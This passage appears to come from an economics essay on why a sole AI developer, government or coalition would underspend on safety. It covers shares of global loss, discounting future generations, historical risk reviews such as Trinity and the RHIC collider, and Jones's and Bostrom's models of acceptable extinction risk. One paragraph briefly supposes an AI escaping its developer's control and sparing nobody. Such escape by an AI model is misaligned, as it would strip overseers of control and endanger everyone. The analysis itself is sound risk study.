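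EPA soon followed the new policy. Its analysis of a proposal to repeal carbon limits on power plants put no price on climate damage, according to E&E News' *EPA leaves social cost of carbon on the cutting-room floor*. On 14 September 2026 the agency finalized most of that repeal and proposed to remove the remaining limits. EPA (2026) estimates that the final rule will save up to $310 billion. The Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, has sued to stop the rule, as its staff explain in Hankins, Doniger and Levin (2026), *The EPA Cooks the Books in Trying to Cook the Planet*.

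Clark leaves out a dollar figure on the grounds that the uncertainties are too great, from the future growth of the world economy to the right discount rate. But a harm without a dollar figure can easily be counted as zero when compared with costs that have one. Estimates of AI risk are far more uncertain than estimates of climate damage, so a government that applied the same rule to AI might count almost none of the expected deaths, including those in its own country.

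### Whether a government acts for its citizens

The 4% share applies if the people in charge want what is best for the country's citizens, but they needn't be selfless. An average American would pay one 330-millionth of the bill for safety and has one of the 330 million lives at risk, so a selfish citizen would want the same safety budget as a government that counted every American. A selfish president would want it too, if the president's share of the costs, the danger and the expected gains were the same as an ordinary citizen's.

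Leaders differ from ordinary citizens in all of these respects. One difference is that their time in office is limited. Suppose a catastrophe is equally likely in each of the next ten years, and a president with four years left cares only about one that happens during those four years. The president counts 40% of the American loss, or 1.6% of the global loss, and leaves 62 times the planner's risk instead of 25 times. This is a pessimistic case, since most presidents presumably care what happens to their families and their country afterwards.

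Secrecy could do more damage. A government might well classify the only advanced AI project in the world, and voters can't object to a risk they don't know about. Suppose the starting risk is 10%, but officials let the public believe it is 1% and set the safety budget the public wants. In the worked example, the country then spends $46 billion too little and ends up with ten times the risk it would have chosen, or about 250 times the planner's.

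Leaders may also gain a great deal. Control of the only advanced AI could make a president or a party very hard to remove, while citizens would gain little and might lose their freedom. By the earlier formula for a lone actor, someone who wanted such power as much as he feared death would accept any risk below 50%. Shulman and Thornley make a similar point about nuclear weapons, writing that leaders "often have selfish incentives for brinkmanship" and may act irrationally under pressure.

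Governments also neglect dangers that offer their leaders no such prize. Shulman and Thornley cite an estimate that Covid-19 cost the United States $16 trillion. At that cost, lowering the annual chance of a similar pandemic by 0.2 percentage points would be worth $32 billion a year. They think the measures they propose would lower the risk by more than that for less money, yet they find that the country seriously underspends on preventing pandemics.

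When President Trump repealed vehicle emissions standards in February 2026, he said the repeal would save Americans $1.3 trillion. According to Bloomberg Government's *Trump Says Climate Repeal Saves $1.3 Trillion. EPA Math Differs* (2026), the administration's own analyses put the costs between hundreds of billions of dollars and more than $1.4 trillion. The repeal may still leave Americans better off, but the government went ahead even though its own highest cost estimate showed a net loss.

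People will give up a lot in a crisis they can see. Jones notes that Americans lost nearly 4% of a year's output during the pandemic by limiting their activity in response to a risk of death of about 0.3%. Much of that caution came from individuals staying at home, which doesn't help against a danger that only the government can reduce.

### Adding members

A joint project counts the losses of all its members. If they bear a share *m* of the global loss, the project leaves 1/*m* times as much risk as the planner would. The table applies this to projects with illustrative sets of members, using approximate populations and the same worked example.

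| Members | Share of world population | Risk compared with the planner's | Safety spending | Expected deaths worldwide |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 4% | 25 times | $148 billion | 500,000 |
| United States and European Union | 10% | 11 times | $165 billion | 210,000 |
| United States and China | 21% | 4.7 times | $181 billion | 94,000 |
| United States, China and India | 39% | 2.6 times | $193 billion | 51,000 |
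| Members with half the world's people | 50% | 2 times | $198 billion | 40,000 |
| Everyone | 100% | Equal | $212 billion | 20,000 |

The first partners matter most. Expanding a project from 4% of the world's people to 50% cuts the factor from 25 to 2 and prevents about 460,000 expected deaths. Adding the other half prevents only 20,000 more. A partner with 10% of the world's people would cut the factor from 25 to about 7 if it joined the United States alone, but only from 2 to 1.7 if it joined a project that already covered half the world.

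If each halving of the risk costs twice as much as the last, adding members makes less difference, because the factor is the square root of 1/*m*. It falls from 5 for the United States alone to 1.4 for a coalition of half the world.

Partners can also justify a measure that is too expensive for one country, such as Shulman and Thornley's $1 trillion example. Partners with a total of about 180 million people would be enough if they valued each life at $7 million, as the United States does. In the corrected version of Jones's baseline, where the United States alone should spend nothing, a coalition would start to spend once it had about 800 million people who valued their lives as Americans do. Poorer partners would count for less in both calculations, so the coalition would need more people.

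States could also make a deal without forming a joint project. *The IAEA Solution*, a study of technology races, describes a pact in which the lagging country agrees not to pursue a dangerous technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. The lagging country can start racing again if the leader breaks the pact. Such a pact could leave the leader as the sole developer of the dangerous technology, but the leader would still consider only the harm to its own citizens when deciding how safe to be, unless the pact required otherwise.

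### Who decides

The 1/*m* rule treats the coalition as a single decision-maker that gives every member's citizens equal weight. Whether a real coalition would behave like that depends partly on how its members split the cost of safety. A member that pays a share *c* of that cost and bears a share *l* of the global loss would want the project to leave *c*/*l* times the planner's risk. If the members split the cost in proportion to their losses, *c*/*l* equals 1/*m* for each of them, so they all want the same level of safety and it doesn't matter how votes are divided among them.

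With any other split, the members disagree. Suppose the United States pays 80% of the cost of a joint project with the European Union. It would choose 20 times the planner's risk, because it pays for most of the safety and gets less than half of the benefit. The European Union would choose 3.6 times the planner's risk, because it pays only 20% of the cost. If the United States controls the project, adding the European Union lowers the risk only from 25 to 20 times the planner's, and only because the European Union helps to pay.

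The effect of a veto depends on what members can block. The more cautious Europeans get their way if each member can block a system's release until it is satisfied with the safety work, but the Americans do if each member can block the safety budget. A veto over release could make the project more cautious than the planner would be. A member that paid nothing towards safety would lose nothing by demanding more of it, and if it also expected little benefit from AI, it might never agree to a release.

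Equal weight is a strong assumption as well. Governments that share a project don't necessarily care about each other's citizens, and a dominant member may value its partners mainly for their money and engineers. If the United States ran a joint project with China and gave each Chinese life half the weight of an American one, the project would leave about 8 times the planner's risk instead of 4.7. If it gave Chinese lives no weight, the factor would be 25, the same as if the United States ran the project alone.

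## How the gap depends on whether the catastrophe is global or local

The shares calculated for states and coalitions are based on a catastrophe that kills the same fraction of people in every country. Many disasters would harm some countries more than others. A cyberattack could black out only one country, and a pandemic could kill far fewer people in a country that had stockpiled a vaccine.

People call a catastrophe global when it harms a very large number of people, but the word also suggests that nobody escapes, including the developer. More victims elsewhere widen the gap, while harm to the developer narrows it.

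### Where the harm falls

Let *a* be the developer's private loss and *b* the external loss, which falls on others. For each dollar the developer loses, the world loses (*a* + *b*)/*a* dollars. If each dollar spent on safety removes the same fraction of the remaining risk, the developer leaves (*a* + *b*)/*a* times as much risk as a planner would.

The table applies this to an American company worth $1.75 trillion, Anthropic's value after its first day of trading. It assumes that the disaster kills everyone in the places it reaches, that it ruins the company if it reaches the United States, and that each life is worth $14.2 million. The last column gives the ratio for a US government that counts every American and nobody else. The table leaves out people who would have been born later.

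| Who is harmed | Company's loss (*a*) | Others' loss (*b*) | Ratio for the company | Ratio for the US government |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The company alone | $1.75 trillion | $0 | 1 | 1 |
| Everyone in the United States | $1.75 trillion | $4,700 trillion | 2,700 | 1 |
| Everyone outside the United States | $0 | $112,000 trillion | No limit | No limit |
| Everyone | $1.75 trillion | $116,000 trillion | 67,000 | 25 |

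As a disaster spreads from the company to the country and then to the world, the company's ratio rises from 1 to 2,700 and then to 67,000. This is because everyone else's loss grows while the company's stays the same, since it can't lose more than it is worth.

A disaster that starts abroad has the opposite effect. If it spreads to the United States as well, it kills another 330 million people and raises the total harm by about 4%. But the gap narrows, because the company and the government now have something to lose. (In reality they would lose something even if only foreigners died, such as customers and trading partners, so the ratio would be very large rather than unlimited.)

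A self-interested developer therefore does least to prevent disasters that would spare it. In the earlier worked example, which valued each life at $1 million, the US government would spend about $148 billion to prevent a catastrophe that would kill everyone, leaving about 500,000 expected deaths. If the same catastrophe would kill only foreigners, the government would spend nothing and leave the full 10% risk. Expected deaths would then be 787 million, nearly 1,600 times as many, even though the catastrophe itself would kill fewer people.

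That comparison assumes that the two disasters need separate remedies, but some safety work would help prevent both. Suppose a catastrophe is equally likely to kill everyone or only foreigners, and each dollar lowers both risks by the same fraction. The US government would then leave about 49 times the planner's risk. That is worse than 25 times, but the money it spent to prevent the disaster that kills everyone would also give foreigners a lot of protection against the one that kills only them.

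### AI disasters that reach the developer, and some that don't

Suppose an AI agent working inside a developer deletes the developer's records or ruins a training run that cost billions of dollars. The developer bears the whole loss, so it has every reason to prevent such failures. It may therefore have an excellent record with its internal systems and still take far too little care over harm to outsiders.

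Suppose criminals use a company's AI to shut down another country's power grid, a million people die, and the scandal costs the company a tenth of its value, or $175 billion. If each life is valued at $14.2 million, the world loses about 82 times as much as the company. That ratio is much smaller than 67,000, but in the worked example a company with less than $200 billion at stake spends nothing on safety. The risk would then be 10%, with 100,000 expected deaths. A planner would spend about $85 billion and reduce expected deaths to 1,400.

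If the same attack would ruin the company, the company would spend $43 billion and cut the risk to about 1.1%. The risk that a developer leaves depends on its own loss, so the ratio is a poor way to compare disasters of different sizes.

Foreign victims could try to raise the developer's loss by suing it, banning its products or retaliating against its country. These threats would be weaker against a sole developer, because a country that banned its products would have no other supplier of advanced AI, and a government that controlled the technology might be too powerful to punish.

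Loss of control over an AI is the most likely of these disasters to affect everyone. A system that had escaped its developer's control would have no obvious reason to spare the developer, so the last row of the table applies. But the developer's decisions depend on what it expects to happen. If its leaders believed the system would stay loyal to them whatever it did to others, they would take no more care than if only outsiders were in danger.

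### Protection and distance

A pandemic falls between these cases, because a country can partly protect itself. Suppose the United States stockpiles enough vaccines and protective equipment to cut American deaths by 90%. Its own loss falls to a tenth, while the loss abroad stays the same, so the ratio of the world's loss to the American loss rises from 25 to about 240.

Protecting one country from a pandemic can make the pandemic more likely. In the worked example, the government would respond to the protection by spending $46 billion less on prevention, and the risk of the pandemic would rise tenfold, from 0.006% to 0.06%. Expected American deaths would stay at 20,000, because a pandemic would be ten times as likely but only a tenth as deadly at home, so the country's only benefit would be the lower spending. Expected deaths abroad would rise from about 480,000 to 4.8 million.

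The result is less stark if each halving of the risk costs twice as much as the last. The risk then rises about threefold and expected American deaths fall to about a third, so the country gets some of the benefit in saved lives, but foreigners still face three times the danger. If the vaccine were shared and cut deaths by 90% everywhere, foreigners would be no worse off in the first case and better off in the second.

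Models of AI races usually ignore the difference between global and local disasters. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) assumes that a disaster affects all states, but states may still have unequal amounts to lose. An earlier draft, *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Emery, Park and Trager, 2022), gives every state a payoff of zero after a disaster. A state that loses the race to a bitter enemy may already have a payoff close to zero, so it loses little more in a disaster. A sole developer has the most to lose because it is certain of the prize if there is no disaster.

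In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, David Tan assumes that both parties lose the same amount in a catastrophe. He lists this as a limitation, since real exposure probably varies, and leaves unequal losses to later work. His formulas suggest that unequal losses would make little difference to a race, because each racer's own loss still cancels out as long as the two systems are equally safe.

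A sole developer's decision depends heavily on how much of the loss from a catastrophe it would bear. In the earlier example, a system is 90% likely to be safe and costs 1 to deploy, and the two parties together would lose 200 in a catastrophe. The planner, by contrast, waits to deploy until the system is worth 23.3, however the loss is divided.

| Developer's loss | Outsider's loss | Value at which the developer deploys |
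|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 | 12.2 |
| 10 | 190 | 2.2 |
| 0 | 200 | 1.1 |

The last figure is also the threshold for a developer in a race. A sole developer that is fully protected from the catastrophe is as quick to deploy as one in a race, because the expected loss no longer affects its decision.

Engineers can also decide where harm will fall. In *Agencies and Science-Experiment Risk*, Johnson (2016) describes an American navigation satellite that failed to reach orbit in April 1964, carrying 2.2 pounds of plutonium. NASA had designed the power source to burn up high in the atmosphere because it preferred to spread the plutonium around the world rather than let it harm one population. Using NASA's later estimates for another mission, Johnson calculates that the accident caused about 152 cancer deaths.

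If the plutonium had landed on an American city, Americans would have borne most of the harm. Because it scattered worldwide, they bore perhaps 6% of the harm, in line with their share of the world's population at the time. Nobody can trace any of the deaths to the satellite, so no victim could have claimed compensation. NASA still went on to build power sources that could survive a failed launch, and in two later accidents these reached the seabed intact.

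### Whether sharing the danger restrains people

Danger to the developer narrows the gap on paper, but people may not behave as the formulas predict. Johnson tells the story of Mike Mullane, an astronaut who stayed on the space shuttle's upper deck to watch its fiery return through the atmosphere. He was supposed to be sitting by the escape hatch, ready to help the crew bail out. He put his own life at risk for the view, along with the lives of the rest of the crew. (Mullane doubted that the escape system would have worked anyway.)

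Economists call it moral hazard when someone benefits and others bear the cost. Johnson uses the story to show that it can arise even when the decision-maker bears part of the cost. He also cites the sociologist Charles Perrow, who observed that catastrophes are so rare that any one group of managers faces little risk, though the risk to society is substantial.

This limits how much a shared danger can restrain a sole developer. By the earlier formula, a developer for whom catastrophe is 99 times as bad as success is good will accept any risk below 1%. Such a person would stop out of self-interest at a risk of 5%, but would go ahead at a risk of one in a million, even with eight billion other lives at stake.

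### The first atomic test

The United States first tested an atomic bomb in July 1945, in the Trinity test in New Mexico. Germany had surrendered two months earlier, and no other country was close to having a bomb. The project had begun as a race, but by the time of the test its leaders were very nearly sole developers. Emery and colleagues cite Daniel Ellsberg's observation that the project kept taking unnecessary risks after it was clear that Germany would lose.

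The danger that the bomb might ignite the atmosphere made the physicists cautious. According to Emery and colleagues, Edward Teller, who had raised the possibility, privately urged the government to delay so his colleagues could do more calculations and tests. The calculations indicated that ignition was very unlikely, but some of the physicists remained worried until the bomb had been tested.

With about 2.3 billion people alive in 1945, Arthur Compton's limit of three in a million allowed about 6,900 expected deaths. About 420 of those would have been American, fewer than the United States lost in an average week of the war. A government that counted only its own citizens could easily have accepted that risk. A planner who counted everyone might also have accepted it if the bomb shortened the war by even a few days, but would have had to weigh about 16 times as many expected deaths.

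Probably nobody used this limit at the time. Kent (2003), in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, traces it to a magazine interview published in 1959, in which Compton told the novelist Pearl Buck that the calculated risk had come out slightly below the limit. Kent, a physicist at Cambridge, can't see how any calculation could have produced such a number. The Los Alamos report on the question argues from established physics that a runaway reaction is unreasonable to expect, and gives no estimate of its probability.

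In 2000 Kent asked Hans Bethe, a leading physicist on the project, about Compton's figure. Bethe replied through an intermediary that Compton had made it up "off the top of his head" and that it was far too large. Because Compton never corrected the interview, Kent concludes that Compton probably did give the figure and thought a risk of about that size was borderline acceptable. Three years before the interview, Compton had written in his memoir, which Polborn quotes, that it would be better to accept slavery under the Nazis than to run the risk at all.

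Trinity is therefore weak evidence about how much danger people will accept when they share it. The danger led the physicists to investigate, and their findings gave them good reason to go ahead. Nobody knows what they would have done if they had calculated a risk of one in a thousand.

Polborn also discusses Albert Speer, Hitler's armaments minister, who recalled that the physicist Werner Heisenberg could not promise him that a nuclear reaction would stay under control. According to Speer, Hitler was unhappy at the thought that the Earth under his rule might become a glowing star, and such fears contributed to his decision not to pursue a bomb. If so, concern for what he himself would lose restrained Hitler, even though he cared very little about other people's lives. But the story comes from a memoir published in 1970, and Germany was so far from having a bomb that it gave up little by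 stopping.

### The particle-collider reviews

Physicists faced a similar question in 1999, without wartime pressure. Brookhaven National Laboratory, a US government laboratory, was about to start the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC), which smashes gold nuclei together. Some people feared that it might produce a strangelet, a hypothetical particle that could, under very unlikely assumptions, convert the Earth into matter like itself. That would have killed the physicists along with everyone else.

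Brookhaven was under no pressure from a rival to start. CERN, the European physics laboratory, planned a similar experiment, but it was still a few years away. Johnson points out that a delay at Brookhaven might have helped CERN.

Brookhaven's director asked four physicists to review the danger. In *Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at RHIC*, Jaffe, Busza and colleagues concluded that well-established physics firmly excluded a catastrophe and saw no reason to delay the collider. They also noted that cosmic rays, often with as much energy as the collider's particles, have been hitting the Moon for billions of years without destroying it. Such evidence can only put an upper limit on the risk, and the actual risk may be zero.

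Dar, De Rújula and Heinz (1999), a team at CERN, used observations of stars to estimate the risk in *Will relativistic heavy-ion colliders destroy our planet?* If collisions between cosmic rays produced dangerous strangelets, the strangelets would destroy stars, and astronomers would see more explosions than they do. The team derived an upper limit on the risk of about 2 in 100 million over the ten years the collider was due to run, and concluded that the collider would be safe to run for 500 million years.

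Kent found serious mistakes in how both groups described their results. A limit of 1 in 500 million per year allows a 63% chance of destroying the Earth over 500 million years, which is too high to call safe. In the first version of its review, the Brookhaven group described "a comfortable margin of error", although its figures, on cautious assumptions, allowed a risk of 1 in 10,000. With 6 billion people alive, that is up to 600,000 expected deaths.

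After Kent complained, the Brookhaven group revised its figure to 1 in 100,000, or up to 60,000 expected deaths, and removed the word "comfortable". Jaffe and colleagues now said they were not trying to decide how much risk was acceptable, and that they relied on the physics rather than the limits. The US government had approved the experiment partly because of the first version, and as far as Kent knew, Brookhaven never sought new approval.

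With a world population of 6 billion, the CERN limit of 2 in 100 million allows up to 120 expected deaths. Kent argues that the government would never have approved the collider if it had been certain to kill 120 people, and that a small chance of killing everyone is at least as bad as killing the expected number of people for certain. Alvaro de Rújula, one of the CERN physicists, called it "absurd" to multiply the probability by the world's population.

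For a single physicist, the risk was negligible. Kent compares it to an American's chance of being killed by a shark in a given year. At $14.2 million a life, avoiding the risk would be worth 28 cents to one person and less than $300 to a thousand physicists. Avoiding the 120 expected deaths worldwide would be worth $1.7 billion. The physicists faced the same danger as everyone else, but their own share gave them almost no reason to be careful.

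Kent also compares the limits with British rules for radioactive waste, which call for further precautions until the annual risk of serious harm is below one in a million, typically for events that would kill fewer than ten people. Applying the same standard to the world's population would require an annual risk well below 1 in 10¹⁵, even if future generations were given no weight. The CERN limit is about two million times higher.

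Kent accepts that the collider posed no risk if current theory is right. He questions only whether the limits are reassuring by themselves. The reviewers believed the theory, so they didn't knowingly risk anyone's life. Their reviews are therefore better evidence of how people investigate a danger than of how much danger they will accept.

The members of the Brookhaven panel had little incentive to investigate harder. Richard Posner, an American judge who wrote a book on catastrophes, noted that each of them either planned to take part in the experiments or wanted the results for his own work. According to Johnson, one member called the safety question absurd and suggested that the director had commissioned the review because ignoring the question would have hurt the laboratory's reputation. Opponents sued in 1999 and 2000, but no court examined whether the risk was acceptable.

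Delay would have been useful too. Kent thinks that more theoretical work, perhaps with some cautious early experiments, could almost certainly have greatly lowered the limits on the estimated risk. He recommends that society agree on acceptable risk limits before anyone proposes an experiment, and that the debate include experts with no stake in it. Much like Brookhaven, a sole AI developer could wait, but the decision would be made by the people who most wanted to see the results.

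NASA provides another example of overconfident experts. In 1999 its Cassini probe, carrying 72 pounds of plutonium, was due to pass within 500 miles of Earth on its way to Saturn. NASA estimated that the probe had less than a one-in-a-million chance of burning up in the atmosphere, and that about 5,000 people would die if it did. Independent scientists put the toll at between 200,000 and 40 million. Johnson reports that NASA gave software errors a probability of 3 in a trillion. Cassini passed safely, but within weeks NASA lost another spacecraft at Mars because some of its software used English instead of metric units.

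### Weapons that can infect their user

Biological weapons offer stronger evidence that danger to oneself can restrain people. The treaty that bans them is weak, yet few countries or groups have used them. Emery and colleagues cite the philosopher Toby Ord's explanation that such weapons are relatively likely to infect whoever uses them.

Harm to the actor is more likely here than in the collider case. An army that releases a contagious disease near its own troops has a substantial chance of suffering from it, perhaps far more than the 1% at which the lone actor in the earlier example would stop. The army therefore doesn't need to care about anyone else to decide against it. But moral revulsion, fear of retaliation and the difficulty of making such weapons work may also help explain why they are rare, and nobody has measured how much each factor contributes.

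The same fear does less to prevent accidents. A laboratory that develops such a weapon may think a leak is very unlikely, and Emery and colleagues note that a leak can harm many people who had no part in the work. The restraint also depends on the user being vulnerable. Anthrax doesn't normally spread from person to person, so an attacker can release it far away with little danger at home. A vaccine could provide similar protection against a contagious disease. An AI that could design a new virus might also be able to design the vaccine, and the only state with such a system could protect its own people before anyone else knew the virus existed.

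## Whether future generations count

The planner in the earlier calculations counted only living people. If humanity died out, everyone who would have been born later would also miss their chance to live. A planner who counts those lives would want a sole developer to be much more careful.

### Two planners

The *present planner* counts everyone alive today. The *long-term planner* counts them as well as everyone who would be born later.

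Suppose that without a catastrophe humanity would last another 10,000 years, with 100 million births a year. That makes a trillion future lives, 125 times today's population of 8 billion. If humanity went extinct, the present planner would then count 8 billion lives as lost, and the long-term planner would count 1,008 billion.

In the earlier worked example, which valued each life at $1 million, the present planner spent $212 billion on safety. The long-term planner would spend $309 billion and leave 1/126 as much risk. The developer with $1 trillion at stake would therefore leave about a million times as much risk as the long-term planner.

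These figures give a life in the year 12,000 the same weight as one today. Many economists instead discount the future, counting a benefit for less the later it comes. At a discount rate of 1% a year, 100 million births a year, continuing forever, count as only 10 billion lives, or 1.25 times today's population. A long-term planner who discounted at this rate would spend $228 billion and leave a little under half as much risk as the present planner would.

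### When 99% die and when everyone dies

*Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (Bostrom, 2013) quotes a comparison that the philosopher Derek Parfit made in 1984. Parfit compared peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of people, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. He thought the difference between the two wars was far greater than the difference between peace and the first war, though he expected most people to think the opposite. Civilisation is only a few thousand years old, and the Earth will stay habitable for at least another billion years, so killing the last 1% could prevent nearly all of human history.

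The table quantifies the comparison, assuming that births fall almost to zero after the 99% war, then climb steadily back to 100 million a year over 300 years.

| How the planner counts the unborn | Lives lost if 99% die | Lives lost if everyone dies |
|---|---|---|
| Not at all | 7.9 billion | 8 billion |
| Discounted at 1% a year | 14.8 billion | 18 billion |
| In full, for 10,000 years | 22.9 billion | 1,008 billion |

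If a catastrophe kills everyone instead of 99% of people, it adds only 80 million deaths for a planner who counts just the people alive today, but it makes the loss 44 times as large for a long-term planner who doesn't discount. Discounting at 1% a year removes most of that difference, because the births that still count for much fall in the first few centuries, and a slow recovery would prevent many of those births even if 1% of people survived.

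The two planners therefore disagree most about extinction, where the long-term planner counts 126 times as many lost lives as the present planner. In the disaster from which humanity recovers, the long-term planner counts about three times as many.

Survival alone doesn't guarantee recovery. Bostrom defines an existential risk as one that threatens either extinction or the permanent and drastic destruction of humanity's potential. A catastrophe that left a few survivors who could never rebuild would fit the definition. A future in which machines without consciousness replaced people would also fit, even if it were rich, because nobody would be there to enjoy the wealth.

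### Why even a world government might do too little

Bostrom gives an economic argument for why the world spends too little on preventing extinction. Safety from extinction is a public good, meaning everyone benefits whether or not they paid, and one person's safety doesn't reduce another's. Markets tend to provide too little of such goods because whoever pays gets only a small part of the benefit.

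Most of the people who would benefit from greater care haven't been born. They might gladly pay the present generation enormous sums for it, but they can't. Bostrom concludes that "even a world state may capture only a small fraction of the benefits".

In the worked example, a world government that cared only about the people who elected it would act like the present planner. Its 0.00025% risk of catastrophe amounts to 20,000 expected deaths among the living and the expected loss of 2.5 million future lives. Spending another $97 billion, or about $12 for each person alive, would prevent more than 99% of both losses.

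If future generations count, there is also a limit to what a coalition can achieve. The United States alone would leave about 3,100 times as much risk as the long-term planner would, and a coalition of half the world's people would leave about 250 times as much. If every country joined, the factor would still be 126.

This assumes that the living give the unborn no weight. If voters gave each future life 1% of the weight they gave a living person's, future lives would count as much as another 10 billion living people, and the factor would fall from 126 to 56. A government could also borrow to pay for safety and leave later generations to repay the loan, although they can't agree to it in advance. Bostrom remarked in an online discussion of his later paper *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* that governments often borrow to fund current consumption instead.

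Bostrom considers numbers of future lives well above a trillion. If a billion people lived on Earth at any one time for a billion years, about 10¹⁶ people would live in total, more than a million times today's population. By his reckoning, cutting the risk of extinction by a millionth of a percentage point would then be worth at least 100 million lives. He gives far larger figures for a future in which people settle other planets or minds run on computers.

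Counting so many lives doesn't always justify an unlimited budget. If each dollar removes the same fraction of the remaining risk, a planner who counts 10¹⁶ lives would spend $493 billion, little more than twice what a planner who counts only people alive today would spend. But if each halving of the risk costs twice as much as the last, counting 10¹⁶ lives raises the budget from $893 billion to about $1,000 trillion, several times the world's annual output.

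### Discounting lives

Discounting future money makes sense because people will probably be richer later, so an extra dollar will matter less to them, and because a promised benefit may never arrive. *Pure time preference*, by contrast, gives a benefit less weight only because it comes later. Ord (2024), in *Robust Longterm Comparisons*, writes that almost all philosophers reject this as unfair to later people, while economists commonly use a rate such as 1% a year.

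At a discount rate of 1% a year, one death today counts as much as about 150 deaths in 500 years, or more than 20,000 in 1,000 years. Ord calculates that a harm that began in 500 years and lasted a billion years would count for less than one year of the same harm today. According to *The Economics of p(doom)*, a planner who discounts the future may even choose an AI boom that is sure to end in extinction, provided the boom is large and the end is far enough away.

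Discounting future lives is easier to defend when it reflects the chance that those people will never exist, whatever the AI developer does. Bostrom notes that the Stern Review, a British government report on climate change, assumed a 0.1% chance of extinction each year. At that rate, a future with 100 million births a year would count as 100 billion lives, or 12.5 times today's population. At 1%, it would count as 10 billion.

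Other dangers weaken the case for making AI safe, because a future that will probably end soon anyway is worth less. *The Paradox of Doom* (2025) argues that the prospect of extinction makes people impatient, and that acknowledging the risk reduces the incentive to prevent it. It separates this effect from the impatience a person may feel because they will die even if the species survives.

Whether to slow technology down can depend on small differences in the discount rate. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) weighs the benefits of faster science against the chance that it leads to extinction. With the low risk estimates of superforecasters, people with a strong record of prediction, the break-even discount rate is about 0.05% a year, and anyone with a higher rate should want science to continue. With the higher estimates of specialists in the relevant dangers,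 it is 1.4%, so even someone who used the economists' usual 1% would prefer a pause.

### The case for counting only the living

Some people reject the long-term planner's reasoning altogether because they think failing to create someone harms nobody. On this view, extinction is terrible for the 8 billion people it kills, but the trillion missing lives are not a further loss to anyone. Philosophers call such views *person-affecting*. People who hold them needn't be selfish, and may care deeply about every stranger alive.

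A person-affecting view can still count people who will be born whatever the developer does. If a disaster left survivors, their children might live in misery and have good reason to complain, whereas after extinction there would be no such children. Someone who held this view could therefore think a disaster with survivors worse than extinction, which reverses Parfit's ranking.

Other people think the end of humanity matters for reasons besides the number of future lives lost. Bostrom quotes the philosopher Robert Adams, who saw the future of humanity as a vast shared project that deserves our loyalty. Bostrom also suggests that people may have a duty to pass on what their ancestors left them. But he cites James Lenman, who argued that it makes little difference when humanity ends, as long as it isn't too soon.

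People disagree about how much the living care about the distant future. One participant in the discussion of Bostrom's later paper pointed to falling birth rates and the slow response to climate change as signs that people care mostly about those they know. Another replied that governments plan decades ahead for the climate and centuries ahead for nuclear waste. Bostrom answered that governments spend much less on such things than on the comfort of their present citizens. This makes the present planner a better description of how governments behave, but it doesn't settle how they should behave.

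A separate objection is that nobody knows enough about the distant future to weigh it. Humanity might die out soon for some other reason, or later lives might be wretched. Uncertainty about the number of future people reduces the expected loss but doesn't eliminate it, since a 1% chance of a trillion lives is still 10 billion lives in expectation. But this reasoning needs a limit, because if even a minute chance of 10¹⁶ lives outweighs everyone alive, speculation about the far future could override any present need. Bostrom acknowledges that very small probabilities are an unsolved problem for theories that add up lives.

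Uncertainty about whether future lives will be good is harder to deal with, because it could reduce the expected loss from extinction or even turn it into a gain. But Bostrom argues that not yet knowing what is worth wanting is a reason to prevent extinction, so that wiser successors can find out.

### Gambling on riches

AI could also bring large benefits to people alive today. In *The A.I. Dilemma* (a 2023 working paper, published in a journal in 2024), Jones asks how much risk of extinction those benefits would justify. He later estimated how much the United States should spend on AI safety.

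In Jones's simplest model, AI raises incomes by 10% for each year that people run it, with a 1% chance each year of killing everyone. Jones values a year of an American's life at about $250,000, roughly six times what the average American consumes in a year. That multiple rises as people get richer, because extra money matters less to them and staying alive matters more. People should switch the AI off when the multiple reaches ten, because the growth rate is ten times the risk.

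How long people would choose to run the AI depends on how quickly extra money loses its value. Under logarithmic utility, a common assumption, they would run it for 40 years, become 55 times as rich and accept a one-in-three chance of extinction. If extra money loses its value faster, which Jones thinks is more plausible, they would stop after four and a half years, become 57% richer and accept a 4% chance of extinction. If the yearly risk of extinction were 2%, they would never start under either assumption.

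In *At what point do we decide AI's risks outweigh its promise?* (2024), an article from Stanford's economic policy institute (SIEPR), Jones warns that AI entrepreneurs who are very tolerant of risk may take gambles the average person would refuse. He also expects poor people to accept more risk than rich people, because extra income is worth more to them.

Counting the unborn makes no difference in Jones's simplest model, because they would gain from higher incomes in the same proportion as they would lose from extinction. Ord shows that this holds much more widely. If AI would make every future life *k* times as good, a planner should accept any chance of survival above 1/*k*, whatever the discount rate and however many people would be born. If lives would be ten times as good, a planner would accept any chance of extinction below 90%, whether or not they counted future generations.

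This answer applies when the only alternative is to give up AI forever. Ord compares this case to someone dying of thirst, who would pay a million dollars for a bottle of water but has no reason to if a nearby shop sells water for a dollar. A sole developer can make AI safer by waiting, and Ord points out that the discount rate does matter when people must choose between delay and risk.

### Gambling on longer lives

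In a richer model, Jones lets AI reduce deaths from disease as well as raise incomes. The risk of extinction now comes all at once, when people adopt the AI. The table gives the highest risk his planner would accept if AI raises growth from 2% to 10% a year. The last column assumes that AI also raises life expectancy from 100 to 200 years.

| How quickly extra money loses its value | Higher growth only | Higher growth and lives twice as long |
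|---|---|---|
| Slowly (near-logarithmic utility) | 35% | 57% |
| Faster | 4.9% | 29% |
| Faster still | 1.9% | 26.5% |

Longer life is so valuable here because it doesn't lose its value the way extra money does. Someone who would otherwise die of cancer may accept a risk of dying from AI, since only their total risk of death matters to them. Jones notes that his model treats the certain death of 10% of people as equivalent to a 10% chance that everyone dies. A long-term planner who agreed with Parfit would not treat them as equivalent.

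Jones's planner counts future births, but giving more weight to the future can either lower or raise the acceptable risk. In a version where AI brings unlimited wealth but no longer lives, it lowers the acceptable risk from 7.1% to 3.1%. If AI also doubles life expectancy, the same change raises it from 30% to 91%, because future generations would live longer too and, with the birth rate Jones holds fixed, the population would grow faster forever.

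Houlden describes a later version of the model in *'The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk'* (2024), which summarizes and extends Jones's work. In that version, the acceptable risk is about 25% when AI brings unlimited wealth and doubles life expectancy. Both versions compare adopting AI now with never adopting it, so they can't show how long the long-term planner would wait.

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) examines the choice from the standpoint of people alive today. Superintelligence means AI far more capable than any human. Bostrom assumes that the average person has 40 years left to live, and that a successful superintelligence would cure ageing and keep everyone's yearly risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old. People would then live about 1,400 more years on average.

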